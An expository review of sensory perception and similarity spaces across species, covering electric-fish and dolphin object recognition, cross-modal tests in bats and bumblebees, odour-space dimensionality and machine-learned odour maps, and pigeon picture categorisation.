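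The fish took different components with the same electric colour at similar rates, which suggests they used the ratio, though 32 trials per condition could be too few to detect a moderate difference. The difference between their responses to capacitors and to real larvae suggests that smell or other cues also matter. Gottwald and colleagues think the preference may be inborn because the fish responded quickly and didn't change their behaviour during the experiment. But the fish were caught in the wild and had probably eaten many larvae before.

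A capacitor and a larva are thus alike enough for an elephantnose fish to try to eat either, though no person would confuse them by sight. The fish can also tell apart the tubes with hidden circuits, which look identical but differ electrically. It could probably tell a water plant from a lifelike plastic copy too, since the copy would lack the capacitance of living tissue.

Electric colour gives some support to the shared-structure view. People recognise fish, water plants and insect larvae as groups by sight, and these groups also differ in a physical property unrelated to their appearance. The differences were present in the signals at the electric fish's skin, so its brain did not create them. However, the electric fish's preference for one kind of larva over the others suits its diet, as the local-tuning view predicts.

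### Location, size and solidity

Bats, electric fish and animals that rely on sight have to work out an object's location, size and solidity from signals that mix these properties. A loud echo may come from something large, close or hard, and a strong electric image from something large, close or highly conductive. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* therefore describes single echoes as incomplete and ambiguous. A single view is too, because a nearby cup and a distant barrel can cover the same angle.

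Comparing two measurements often helps an animal perceive objects. The cue an electric fish uses to judge distance cancels out the overall strength of the electric image, just as comparing the responses of different receptors in the eye cancels out the brightness of a light. An animal can make further comparisons by moving, because near and far objects shift by different amounts.

Echoes and electric fields work well for locating objects. Bats use the delay of an echo, and electric fish use the slope of the electric image. It is less certain how well these senses work for judging size. Bats can recognise an object at several sizes, but in the experiment with virtual objects they did not combine angle and distance to judge an object's true width.

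Vision, echolocation and electric sensing all measure solidity indirectly. People rely on whether light passes through an object, and adult bats on whether a wide object returns a strong echo. An electric fish can't simply use the strength of the pulse, because solid metal increases it and solid plastic reduces it. All three senses easily detect a boulder, so an animal using any of them should go around it. However, this agreement about obstacles fits both the local-tuning view and the shared-structure view.

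## Recognising one object through two senses

Dolphins, fruit bats and elephantnose fish have sonar or an electric sense as well as sight, so researchers can test whether two senses in the same animal sort objects the same way. The animal learns to recognise an object through one sense and then has to pick it out through the other without further training. Researchers call this cross-modal recognition. According to *Cross-modal sensory transfer*, a commentary in *Science*, biologists thought only vertebrates could do it until a 2020 experiment with bumblebees.

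### Ruling out easier solutions

An animal could pass such a test simply by having learned which look goes with which echo. People learn to link a rose's appearance with its scent in this way, although the two have nothing in common. To rule out this explanation, experimenters use objects that the animal has never seen and echolocated at the same time. They also focus on the first trials with each object, or give no rewards during the test, so that the results don't reflect pairings learned during the test.

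The animal could also pass the test using only one sense. Harley and DeLong (2008), in *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin*, point out that a dolphin able to echolocate both the sample and the options could match sounds. To make the dolphin use sight, experimenters therefore hold objects in the air, where its sonar doesn't work. They make it use echoes by putting the objects in an underwater box behind black Plexiglas, which blocks light but lets sound through.

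### Dolphins that match echoes to sights

In an experiment published in 1995, Adam Pack and Louis Herman tested an eight-year-old bottlenose dolphin called Elele with plastic pipes joined into odd shapes. Discover's *Seeing With Sonar* describes how an assistant held a shape above the water for a few seconds before Elele chose between two submerged boxes, one of which contained a matching shape. She was right 14 times out of 16. In the reverse test, she echolocated a shape in a box and chose between two shapes held in the air, and was right 13 times out of 16. A dolphin that guessed would score 13 or more only about 1% of the time.

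With only two options, a single feature might be enough to tell the shapes apart. In *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses*, Pack and Herman (1996) therefore put the same shapes into 25 new pairs, in which the feature that distinguished a shape from its old partner might not distinguish it from the new one. On the first two trials with each pair, Elele was right 49 times out of 50 when she examined a shape by echolocation and matched it by sight, and 44 times out of 50 in the other direction. But she had already matched these shapes in the earlier tests, so she could have relied partly on learned links between a shape's echoes and its appearance.

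Harley and DeLong report that Elele did worse with objects she had not already matched within each sense separately, and that she beat chance on only two of four pairs of unfamiliar objects. But she could use a paddle to indicate that neither option matched the sample, so she wasn't just choosing the more similar option.

An experiment that Heidi Harley and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 2003 is better at ruling out learned pairings, because it sometimes rewarded choosing an object that didn't match the sample. An adult dolphin called Toby learned 18 sets of three unfamiliar junk objects, always perceiving the sample through one sense and the options through the other. He usually earned a fish for choosing the object identical to the sample. But in six of the sets, the correct choices for two of the objects were swapped. After sensing a corkscrew, for example, he earned a fish only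 for choosing a pumpkin, and vice versa.

On 672 trials with swapped pairs, Toby chose the identical object 498 times and the rewarded one only 90 times. If he had been learning from the rewards which echo went with which appearance, he should have learned the swapped pairs as easily as the others. Something else must have connected the corkscrew's echoes with its appearance.

### Is it shape that the dolphins recognise?

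Pack and Herman concluded that echoes give a dolphin a rich spatial representation of an object. Harley, Fellner and Losch (2013) doubt this in *Dolphin Echolocation Is Not Seeing with Sound*. They built sets of three objects from identical pieces of plastic pipe, so that only the arrangement of the pieces differed. A dolphin matched these objects correctly 45% of the time by echoes alone and 67% by sight alone, where guessing would give 33%. He scored 81% by echoes with junk objects, which also differed in size and material, so he wasn't a poor echolocator.

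A dolphin that learns so little from echoes about how an object's parts fit together can't have much structural information to help it recognise the object by sight. Elele's shapes had similar surface areas, but Pack and Herman made them from pipes of various sizes and types, so she may have had additional cues. Harley and DeLong suggest that one distinctive angle, or the amount of material in one part of the object, could be enough to identify it when there are only two or three options.

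How well a dolphin matches shapes across senses also depends on what the shapes are made of. Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2021), in *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation*, made the same four shapes in four different ways. Ginsan, a male dolphin in Hong Kong, inspected each sample by echolocation and then chose a match by sight from options made in the same way. With four options, he was right 92.7% of the time when the shapes were air-filled pipes and 88.5% when they were pipes wrapped in soft foam. With water-filled pipes and rows of foam balls, he scored only 62.5% and 58.3%, even though he had just two options.

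Ginsan chose correctly in 30 of the 48 trials with water-filled pipes, which Wei and colleagues count as better than chance. But a dolphin that guessed would do at least that well about 5.6% of the time, just above their 5% threshold. Ginsan may not have recognised these shapes, even though the water-filled pipes looked exactly like the air-filled ones.

Differences in the echoes may explain these results. In a computer simulation, the echo from a simple water-filled cylinder was about 14 decibels weaker than from an air-filled one, or about one twenty-fifth as intense, because sound bounces off the air inside a pipe but passes through water. The foam balls scattered sound in many directions. Practice may also have contributed, because the researchers ran the four tests at different times and spent most of their effort on air-filled pipes.

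Each of these studies depends largely on one dolphin. The animal data in *A dolphin-inspired compact sonar for underwater acoustic imaging* also came from Ginsan. Testing one animal can show that a dolphin is able to do something, but it can't explain why dolphins differ. For example, Elele did about equally well from echoes to sight and from sight to echoes, while Toby averaged 79% from echoes to sight and 65% from sight to echoes. This difference could be due to the animals, the objects or the boxes.

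### Bats and fish that favour one sense

An animal that can detect an object with two senses may learn it through only one of them. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, found that Egyptian fruit bats learned an object's three-dimensional shape only by sight, even when they could also echolocate it. According to Tel Aviv University's account of the study, *Fruit bats can transform echoes into images* (2019), the bats had to tell a triangle from a cylinder and couldn't in total darkness. Either they couldn't use what they had seen to interpret the echoes, or the echoes of these two objects were too hard to tell apart.

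The bats did succeed in the other direction. After learning in the dark to tell a smooth object from one with holes in it, they recognised the objects by sight. A bat could have done this just by connecting an irregular echo with an irregular surface, a connection it might have learned from other objects. That would require much less than turning echoes into visual images, which is how the university describes the result.

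Elephantnose fish can recognise an object by sight after learning it through their electric sense, and vice versa. In 2016, Sarah Schumacher and her team trained ten of them to swim towards either a sphere or a cuboid (University of Bonn, *Small brain*, 2016). The researchers ruled out sight by working in darkness, and ruled out the electric sense by using objects with the same electrical properties as the water.

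The objects had equal volumes, according to *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface for Active Electrolocation*, so the fish couldn't choose the larger one. Schumacher (2018), in *From Perception to Cognition*, reports that the lateral line played no part. This third sense detects movements of the water, and the fish might have used it in both parts of the test. Biologists don't yet understand how electric images encode shape, so it is less clear what the fish recognised.

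A later experiment shows that a fish can fail to recognise an object by sight even when its eyes provide enough information. In *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) let five fish learn to tell metal objects apart using both sight and their electric sense. They then replaced the metal with red jelly that conducted electricity as well as the water did, so the fish could see the objects but not sense them electrically. Three of the five fish then performed no better than chance.

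The researchers then cut the nerve connection to the electric organ in two of these three fish, and those two scored 80% and 82% with the same jelly objects. While the electric sense was working, it detected only open water where the fish saw an object, and at a distance of one centimetre the fish relied on the electric sense. An animal's failure to recognise an object through a second sense is therefore weak evidence that it has no description of the object common to both senses.

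### Cubes and spheres for bumblebees

In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020) trained bees to tell cubes from spheres. One shape held sugar solution and the other bitter quinine. Some bees learned in the dark, by touch. Others learned in the light, where a transparent barrier kept them from touching the objects. When the bees were then limited to the other sense, they still spent more time at the shape that had held sugar.

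Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees must have internal representations that aren't tied to any one sense. That seems right for whatever property the bees used, but that property may have been simple. A cube has edges and corners and a sphere has none, so a bee could solve the task by looking for an edge it had felt. Testing trained bees with a pyramid, or with a cube with rounded edges, would help show whether they recognise more than edges and corners.

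In the published data, the bees spent a smaller share of their time at the correct shape when they had to switch between touch and sight than when they used the same sense throughout. This would be expected if only part of what they learned through one sense carried over to the other.

Bumblebees can recognise by sight a spatial pattern they learned by smell. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned an arrangement of scented holes later favoured the same arrangement when they could see it. The paper compares this with identifying a clothes peg by feeling for it in a bag, but the bees' movements cast doubt on whether they explored the whole pattern as thoroughly as a person would feel the peg.

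### Two similarity spaces in one animal

An object may most resemble one thing to one sense and something else to another, even if an animal can identify it correctly with either. Harley, Roitblat and Nachtigall (1996) chose such objects for *Object Representation in the Bottle-Nosed Dolphin*. A grey plastic cylinder looked much like a grey steel one, but its echoes were more like those of a white plastic one. A young female dolphin called BJ matched these objects correctly 70–77% of the time using vision or echolocation alone. When she could use both, her accuracy immediately rose to 95%.

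This shows that BJ combined her senses, but she could have done so by relying on whichever sense separated the objects better, without a common description of them. It also shows that the grey plastic cylinder had different neighbours in her two similarity spaces. This is the same kind of reversal as with the feather and the ink, but within one animal.

Toby's results show how far two senses can agree. Harley and DeLong give his accuracy with three of his sets, where guessing would give 33%:

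| Objects | Echoes only | Sight only | Echoes to sight | Sight to echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant, tin cup, foam cones | 89% | 92% | 89% | 95% |
| Helmet, horn, plunger | 67% | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| Baby bottle, tree pan, wood massager | 97% | 100% | 62% | 39% |

Toby had some trouble with the second set whenever he had to use echoes. The third set is more revealing because he could easily tell its objects apart by echoes or by sight, but often failed to match them across the two senses. The differences he noticed most by sonar were apparently not the ones he noticed most by sight. Practice may explain some of the gap between his results within and across the senses, since he always did the cross-sense task with a set before using either sense alone.

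His errors with the first set suggest the same thing. By echoes alone, he confused the elephant only with the foam cones, while by sight he confused it most often with the tin cup. But he made only five errors in each condition, so this evidence is weak.

Elephantnose fish also seem to recognise objects by different properties depending on the sense they use. Schumacher and colleagues found that fish able to use the electric sense recognised the object to avoid by specific features, while fish relying on sight recognised it by its overall dimensions.

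Recognising an object by sight after only touching it may depend on experience. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart on first seeing them. In 2011, Richard Held and his colleagues came close to testing this with five people who had gained their sight through treatment. Within two days of it, the five could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone, but they couldn't recognise by sight what they had felt. Three of them could do so about a week later, without having practised the task.

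The animals in these experiments had probably used both senses on other objects all their lives. An animal that never sees and echolocates a test object at the same time can't learn to match that object's appearance with its echo, but it may already have learned from other objects that, for example, a wide echo goes with a wide outline.

The shared-structure view and the local-tuning view both predict cross-modal recognition. On the shared-structure view, it is possible because very different senses can pick up the same property of an object. On the local-tuning view, it arises because an animal uses its senses together. An elephantnose fish uses both its eyes and its electric sense to feed and avoid obstacles, so selection and learning would both tend to make the two senses agree. No such pressure makes a bee's senses agree with a dolphin's. Both species might recognise a cube through a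 second sense and still differ in whether they find a pyramid more like the cube or more like a sphere. To find out, researchers would have to give both species the same objects and compare which ones they confuse.

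## Smell and machine-learned maps of odour

The wavelength of light is a good guide to the colour a person will see, and the frequency of sound is a good guide to the pitch they will hear. Smell has no such scale. Molecules differ in size, shape and the atoms they contain, but none of these properties reliably predicts their odour. *Hierarchies of smell* (2026) gives examples in which adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) leaves a molecule's smell unchanged, and others in which it removes the smell completely. Molecules with unrelated structures can also smell almost the same.

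Chemists can calculate thousands of properties for any molecule, but many of them overlap. *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space* started with more than 20,000 properties and found that ten dimensions combining them accounted for over 80% of the variation among odour molecules. The largest dimension mostly reflected a molecule's size and complexity. These dimensions describe chemistry, though, and a nose may respond more strongly to a minor chemical detail than to the largest of them.

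Animals detect odours with olfactory receptors, which are proteins on nerve cells in the nose or antennae. People have about 400 types, compared with three types of cone. One molecule can activate several receptor types, and one type can respond to several molecules (*Similar degenerative patterns of olfactory receptor genes in the giant panda*, 2026). As with cones, one receptor type can't identify a stimulus by itself, so the brain has to compare the responses of many types.

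### Receptors in elephants, people and dolphins

Mammals differ far more in how many types of olfactory receptor they have than in how many types of cone. Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) searched 1,527 vertebrate genomes in *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* and found 2,278 intact genes of the main olfactory receptor family in the African elephant. Dogs have roughly 800 to 1,000, two to three times as many as people, according to *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* (2026). Niimura and Nei (2007) compared eight mammals in *Extensive Gains and Losses of Olfactory Receptor Genes in Mammalian Evolution* and found fewer than 400 working genes in the primates and the platypus, and 800 to 1,200 in the others.

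The bottlenose dolphin has only 60 olfactory receptor genes, according to *Sensommatic*. Even those may not detect odours, because dolphins have lost the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose, according to *Olfactory Receptor Multigene Family in Vertebrates*. Way of life explains some of the variation in the number of genes between species. Policarpo and colleagues found that land vertebrates that returned to the sea repeatedly lost receptor genes, and that the number of genes is related to habitat in mammals and birds.

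The number of receptor types doesn't determine a similarity space, as the mantis shrimp showed for colour. An elephant might use its extra receptors to separate odours that smell the same to a person, to detect fainter traces, or to smell molecules that people can't smell at all. The number also doesn't reflect how varied the receptors are. Two receptors from the same species can differ in up to 80% of their amino acids, according to *Phylogeny, Ecology, and Gene Families Covariation Shaped the Olfactory Subgenome of Rodents*. Comparing close relatives whose receptors differ in known ways is more informative than comparing receptor counts.

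### A fruit fly and its fruit

The fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia* lives in the Seychelles, where it feeds and lays its eggs on noni, a toxic fruit. Its closest relative, *Drosophila simulans*, separated from it about 250,000 years ago and is a generalist, like the common laboratory fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Ripe noni smells of hexanoic and octanoic acid. Matsuo, Sugaya and colleagues (2007) report in *Odorant-Binding Proteins OBP57d and OBP57e Affect Taste Perception and Host-Plant Preference* that both acids attract *D. sechellia* and repel its relatives.

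*Evolution of olfactory circuits in insects* (Zhao and McBride, 2020) reviews what has changed in the fly's antennae. Insects smell with tiny hollow hairs, each containing a few nerve cells. *D. sechellia* has more than twice as many of one type of hair, whose cells respond to noni odours, and twice as many of a second type, in which one of the cells has become more sensitive to hexanoic acid. Other cells have become less sensitive to acetic acid, which indicates the rotting fruit that its relatives prefer.

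The first type of hair contains the receptor Or22a. In *D. sechellia*, it responds more to methyl esters and less to ethyl esters than it does in *D. melanogaster*. Noni gives off an unusually high proportion of methyl esters. When researchers gave *D. sechellia* the *D. melanogaster* version of the gene, noni attracted the flies less from a distance. This experiment is much better evidence than a correlation between receptors and diet. However, the generalist *D. simulans* has the same change in tuning, so the change probably evolved before the taste for noni, much as bees' receptors evolved before flowers.

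The extra cells might matter too. If the brain pools their signals, doubling the cells should divide the noise by √2, as in the receptor-noise model for colour. Differences that those cells detect would then count for about 1.4 times as much, and the fly's similarity space would stretch in the directions most useful for finding noni. But Zhao and McBride caution that nobody had shown that the altered numbers affect behaviour. *Odorant Receptors Mediating Avoidance of Toxic Mustard Oils in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a fly that specialises on mustard plants, which has extra cells with a receptor for mustard oils. *D. melanogaster* avoids these oils.

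These experiments measured attraction, not perceived similarity. One fly species approaches both noni acids and the other avoids both, so the acids may well smell alike to each species. Generalization tests on both species would show whether they do.

### How many dimensions does human smell have?

Researchers often ask people to rate how well words such as "garlic" or "sweaty" fit each odour, then build a similarity space from the ratings, for instance by multidimensional scaling. The results vary widely. Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, contrasts the roughly 400 dimensions that the receptors could provide with an analysis in which one or two dimensions dominated perceived similarity.

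Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla (2013), in *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, arrived at ten. Their method treats the ratings of each odour as a sum of a few basic profiles:

ratings ≈ w₁ × profile 1 + w₂ × profile 2 + …

The weights and the numbers in the profiles can't be negative, so each profile contributes more or less to an odour and profiles can't cancel each other out. An ordinary axis, by contrast, might run from pleasant to unpleasant, so that an odour close to one end is far from the other. Castro and colleagues found that odours formed clusters instead of filling the space evenly. Some of the clustering could come from language, because a word like "minty" already names a category.

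Part of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Suppose one dimension accounts for 40% of the variation in people's ratings and 30 others account for 2% each. A researcher who stops adding dimensions when the next one hardly improves the fit will report a single dimension, while someone who wants to know which odours people can tell apart may need all 31.

Most methods also assume that the space is flat. Researchers at the Salk Institute mapped odour molecules by placing those that often occur together in natural samples close to each other, and found that the distances fitted a curved space (Medical Xpress, 2018). Tatyana Sharpee, one of the researchers, compared this to mapping cities, where the distances between Chicago, New York, Los Angeles and Melbourne are consistent only if the Earth's surface is curved.

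The odour map has hyperbolic curvature, unlike the Earth's surface. Doubling a circle's radius doubles its circumference in a flat plane, but in a hyperbolic plane the circumference is proportional to sinh(r), which grows almost exponentially, so going from a radius of 2 to 4 makes it about 7.5 times as long. That leaves room for a branching tree, whose twigs multiply at every fork. A flat map would need extra dimensions to fit the same tree. But the Salk map shows which molecules occur together in nature, so showing that the sense of smell arranges odours in the same way requires further evidence.

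The structure of receptor responses might also explain how hundreds of receptor types could produce a space with few dimensions. In *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*, Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) build on the idea that the brain identifies an odour from the receptors most sensitive to it, which would let it recognise the odour at different concentrations. They describe a low-dimensional structure inside the much larger space of possible receptor responses.

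### A trillion odours, or ten

In 2014, Caroline Bushdid and three colleagues reported in *Science* that people can distinguish at least a trillion odours. They made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a stock of 128. People sniffed three vials, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. The more ingredients two mixtures shared, the harder they were to tell apart. The researchers found the overlap at which people could distinguish half of the pairs. They then calculated how many mixtures they could choose from the whole stock if no two overlapped by more than that.

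Meister tested this calculation on an imaginary microbe. Each of its 128 odours counts as +1 or −1, and the microbe adds up the values of the 30 odours in a mixture. It approaches if the total is above 2, retreats if the total is below −2, and otherwise does nothing. The microbe has only three responses, but the calculation implies that it can distinguish about 900 billion odours. The same calculation gives more than 10²⁷ colours for a simulation of human colour vision, although experiments suggest a few million at most.

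The microbe responds differently to two mixtures about half the time if they differ by enough ingredients, but among any four mixtures, at least two must produce the same response. Distinguishing many pairs therefore doesn't imply that there are many odours that all differ from one another. Meister also showed that the human results fit a model in which all smells lie on a circle and people can distinguish only ten. He used the model to show that the data can't settle whether the number is ten or a trillion, though he didn't believe that ten was right.

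Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, found that the formula gives an upper limit, so it could show only that people distinguish at most a trillion odours. They also found that small changes in the method changed the estimate by tens of orders of magnitude.

### Mixtures that smell the same

Asking people how similar two odours are requires less extrapolation. In *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues (2013) had 139 people rate the similarity of pairs of mixtures. The researchers predicted the ratings better when they treated each mixture as a single object than when they considered its ingredients separately.

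Ravia, Snitz and colleagues (2020), in *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers*, developed this into a measure of odour distance. They describe each molecule by 21 chemical features, which makes it an arrow in a space with 21 dimensions. A mixture's arrow is the sum of its ingredients' arrows, with stronger-smelling ingredients counting for more. The distance between mixtures u and v is the angle between their arrows:

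angle = arccos[u·v / (|u| × |v|)]

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching features, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine of the angle between them is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the angle is about 0.28 radians. Doubling every number in u wouldn't change the angle.

The measure worked fairly well on 14 new mixtures. Its correlation with people's ratings was −0.76, or −0.69 excluding pairs of identical mixtures. The correlation is negative because a larger angle means less similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure predicted a similarity of 0.75 for rose and violet, and people rated them 0.79. For rose and asafoetida, a foul-smelling resin, it predicted 0.26 and people rated them 0.21.

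The team then looked for olfactory metamers, mixtures that smell the same but share no ingredients. They made 40 pairs, including 24 in which the two mixtures were no more than 0.05 radians apart, a distance at which earlier tests suggested people would struggle to distinguish them. Only three of those 24 pairs were indistinguishable. Some of the three may be flukes, since they were the worst of 24 results, but the team retested one of them and 21 of 24 people still couldn't reliably tell the two mixtures apart.

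The measure is therefore useful for finding candidate matches, but it can't yet guarantee a match. Performance should have got worse at the very smallest angles but didn't, and Ravia and colleagues say they can't explain why.

Colour metamers must exist because people have only three cone types. Odour metamers were not guaranteed in this study, because the researchers used fewer molecules (about 180) than people have receptor types (about 400). The metamers suggest that many receptor types respond in much the same way, or that the brain discards much of their signal. Ravia and colleagues take them as a sign that smell has fewer dimensions than many had thought.

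Two mixtures that smell the same to some individuals may smell different to others. Any two people differ in about 30% of their smell receptors, which could be why three people succeeded in the retest. A dog or a fly might find the same two mixtures quite different, just as a bird would see a difference between the feather and the ink.

### A map learned from molecules and words

Ravia's measure uses 21 features that researchers selected, but a neural network can learn from examples which aspects of a molecule matter. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained one on about 5,000 molecules from two perfume and flavour databases, which describe each molecule with labels such as "creamy" or "grassy".

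One machine-learned map of odour comes from a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms linked by bonds. The network starts with a few numbers for each atom, such as its atomic number and how many hydrogen atoms it is bonded to. It then updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, so that they reflect the surrounding part of the molecule. It adds up the results for all the atoms and reduces them to 256 numbers. A final layer uses these to estimate how likely each of 138 odour labels is to apply to the molecule.

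The 256 numbers are the molecule's position on what Lee and colleagues call the principal odour map. The network predicts the labels from this position alone, so training tends to bring molecules with similar labels together, even if their structures differ. On the map, jasmine and lavender smells form smaller regions within a larger floral one.

To test the network, the researchers chose 400 molecules that were not in its training data. At least 15 trained people smelled each one and rated how well each of 55 words described it. The team then removed molecules that were too weak, contaminated or otherwise unsuitable, which left 323. For 53% of these, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's ratings were. For an older kind of model trained on the same molecules as the network, the figure was 41%.

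This means that the network predicted the panel's average ratings about as well as a typical member did. The result doesn't show that it was as good as the whole panel, because the panel's averages were far more stable than any one person's ratings.

The network did badly on musk, the only label for which it fell outside the range of the human raters. At least five unrelated kinds of molecule smell musky, so the network would need examples of each. It was also tested on 41 sets of three molecules, chosen so that the pair that smelled more alike had less similar structures. It picked the right pair in half of these sets, no better than chance. The older model was right in only 19%, because it tended to treat molecules with similar structures as similar in smell. The network relied less on structural similarity, but it hadn't learned another way to identify the right pair in these hard cases.

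Some of the human data may be misleading too. Lee and colleagues estimated that impurities significantly affected the smell of almost a third of their samples. People described one chemical as buttery, for example, because it contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. The researchers removed the samples they knew or suspected were badly contaminated.

The map places only single molecules, while most natural odours are mixtures, and it ignores concentration, which can change what a molecule smells like. It also represents an average person, although people vary widely. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* (2025) cites an estimate that the molecule accounts for about 41% of the variation in how pleasant people find odours, while differences between individuals account for 54%.

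Other networks have since produced similar maps. *DeepNose* (2024) works from a molecule's three-dimensional shape instead of its list of bonds. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) predicted positions on Lee's map from DeepNose's internal representation with a correlation of 0.85, and found common structure in many other odour spaces. It concludes that different approaches converge on the same underlying dimensions. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because DeepNose draws on the same two databases as Lee's network, and networks trained on the same data tend to agree.

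### Using the human map on other species

Animal data provide a more independent test of the map, because the perfume databases used to build it contain only human descriptions of odours. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, applied the map to 16 datasets from nine species. These included the responses of single malaria mosquito receptors, brain activity in mice, and fruit flies' choices in a T-shaped maze.

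For most of the datasets, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on some of the animal data, using each molecule's position on the map as input, and tested it on the rest. They did the same with standard chemical descriptions of the molecules. In nearly every case, the map predicted the animals' responses at least as well as the chemical descriptions did, and often better. It had no consistent advantage for predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as a drug's side effects, and did worse for receptors that help sense chemicals in the gut.

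This is surprising because insects and mammals evolved their olfactory receptors independently. But the second model weakens the conclusion because it can make predictions using only a small part of the map. If a mosquito receptor's response depended on just five of the 256 numbers, the model could learn to predict it well from those five, even if distances on the whole map were nothing like those in the mosquito's similarity space. Good predictions therefore show that the map contains information that matters to other animals, but they do not show that those animals arrange odours as people do.

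Qian and colleagues made a more direct comparison using data from the olfactory cortex of mice. They compared the distances between pairs of molecules on the map with the differences between the patterns of activity the molecules produced, which is close to comparing two similarity spaces. Other studies also find order in how the mouse brain represents odours. *Representational maps in the brain* describes recordings from several hundred nerve cells at a time, in which chemically related odours produced related patterns. Burton, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping odorant sensitivities reveals a sparse but structured representation*, report structure even in the signals arriving at the olfactory bulb.

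*Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2026) links such signals to features from a network trained on human descriptions of odours. It calculates how much each feature contributes to predicting the mouse's responses to 59 odours. Eight of the ten main patterns in these contributions each matched the bulb's sensitivity to a single chemical class, and a ninth matched two classes. Features learned from human descriptions therefore reflect chemical groups that also matter in a mouse's brain. But agreement about broad classes could hide many differences within them, as with the faces and fruit in the earlier example of neural matrices.

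### Smell and metabolism

Qian and colleagues suggest that a map built from human descriptions of odours can also be informative about flies because of metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep organisms alive. Plants, animals and microbes make many of the same molecules by similar reactions. An animal that can recognise the products of ripening, decay or illness has an advantage, whatever receptors it uses.

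To test this, they used a database of known reactions in 17 species, including plants and microbes. They defined the metabolic distance between two molecules as the smallest number of reactions needed to turn one into the other. If one enzyme turns A into B and another turns B into C, A and C are two steps apart. For each distance from 1 to 12, they sampled 50 pairs of odour molecules and compared metabolic distance with distance on the map.

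The map's correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for two measures of chemical structure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so the map left about 14% unexplained and the better structural measure left 36%. The difference was clearest when a single reaction changed a molecule's structure substantially but hardly changed its smell.

Qian and colleagues also found that, among 214 molecules from 303 essential oils, those that occur in the same plant were closer together on the map than chance would predict. The effect was about twice as large on the map as in a measure of structure. In one pair from rose oil and another from orange oil, the two molecules had very different structures, but plants make all four from the same starting compound.

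The words used for training may have built some of this pattern into the map, because people often name smells after their sources. If perfumers call two molecules "jasmine" because both occur in jasmine, the network will place them close together, and the map will seem to show independently that they occur together in nature. This could explain part of the result for essential oils without invoking evolution. It explains less about mosquitoes and mice, whose responses to the molecules don't depend on the labels.

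Some older evidence doesn't depend on the network. Qian and colleagues describe work from about 20 years earlier by Christine Chee-Ruiter, who found that some fruity compounds smell sulphurous at higher concentrations and are linked to reactions that occur in decay. She also reported that exposure to one odour affected how people perceived metabolically related but structurally different odours.

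### Similar maps, different meanings

Qian and colleagues conclude that different species' Umwelten may have more in common in smell than biologists had thought. If so, smell is some of the best evidence so far for the shared-structure view. Metabolic pathways existed long before noses, and most of them, unlike flowers, did not evolve to be noticed. A group of odours from the same pathway is a reasonable candidate for a natural kind, because an animal that smells one can predict the others.

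A defender of local tuning can reply that flies, mice and people all eat plants and need to avoid rot, so their needs overlap as well. Learning could also produce some of the agreement. An orange smells of both citronellal and alpha-terpineol, so an animal that often smells oranges could learn to connect the two.

A map of odour similarity does not show whether an odour attracts or repels an animal, so an odour can have the same neighbours on two species' maps but a completely different meaning to each. Hexanoic and octanoic acid are closely related molecules, and each of the fruit fly species treats them alike, but they attract one species to its food and repel the others. Changes in the receptors can also alter the map itself. The retuned Or22a receptor, for instance, should change how far apart a methyl ester and an ethyl ester are in the fly's receptor space.

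Specialists are therefore the animals most likely to show which of the two views is right, and Qian and colleagues expect that some would represent the odours of their special food quite differently from people. They did not analyse *D. sechellia*. One could train it and *D. melanogaster* on the same set of odours, measure which ones each species confuses, and compare both results with the human map. If most of the structure comes from metabolism, the two species should confuse the same odours in nearly every case except the smells of noni.

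## Visual object categories in pigeons, rodents, monkeys and humans

In experiments with photographs, pigeons can pick out pictures that contain trees, and monkeys can separate living things from objects, even in pictures they have never seen. An animal that sorts pictures the way a person does may have the same category, or it may be following a different rule that happens to fit those pictures.

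*Visual Categorization* (Binxu Wang, 2026) describes a learner that is rewarded for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in another. The learner could be separating birds from fish or animals that fly from animals that swim, since both rules fit the training examples. Testing it with a penguin, a bird that swims, would show which of the two rules it is using. A robin wouldn't help, since both rules put it with the flamingo. Responses to new cases therefore reveal more about the rule than accuracy in training, which an animal can achieve by memorising every picture. But new cases can only distinguish between rules that would sort them differently.

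### Pigeons sorting photographs

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to peck when a photograph contained people and not when it didn't. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended this to trees, water and one particular woman. The pigeons saw 80 slides in each session. About half contained the target, and pecking earned food only while one of those was showing. The pictures were hard to classify because some trees were distant or partly hidden, the water ranged from the Atlantic Ocean to puddles, and many pictures without water contained something shiny, smooth or blue.

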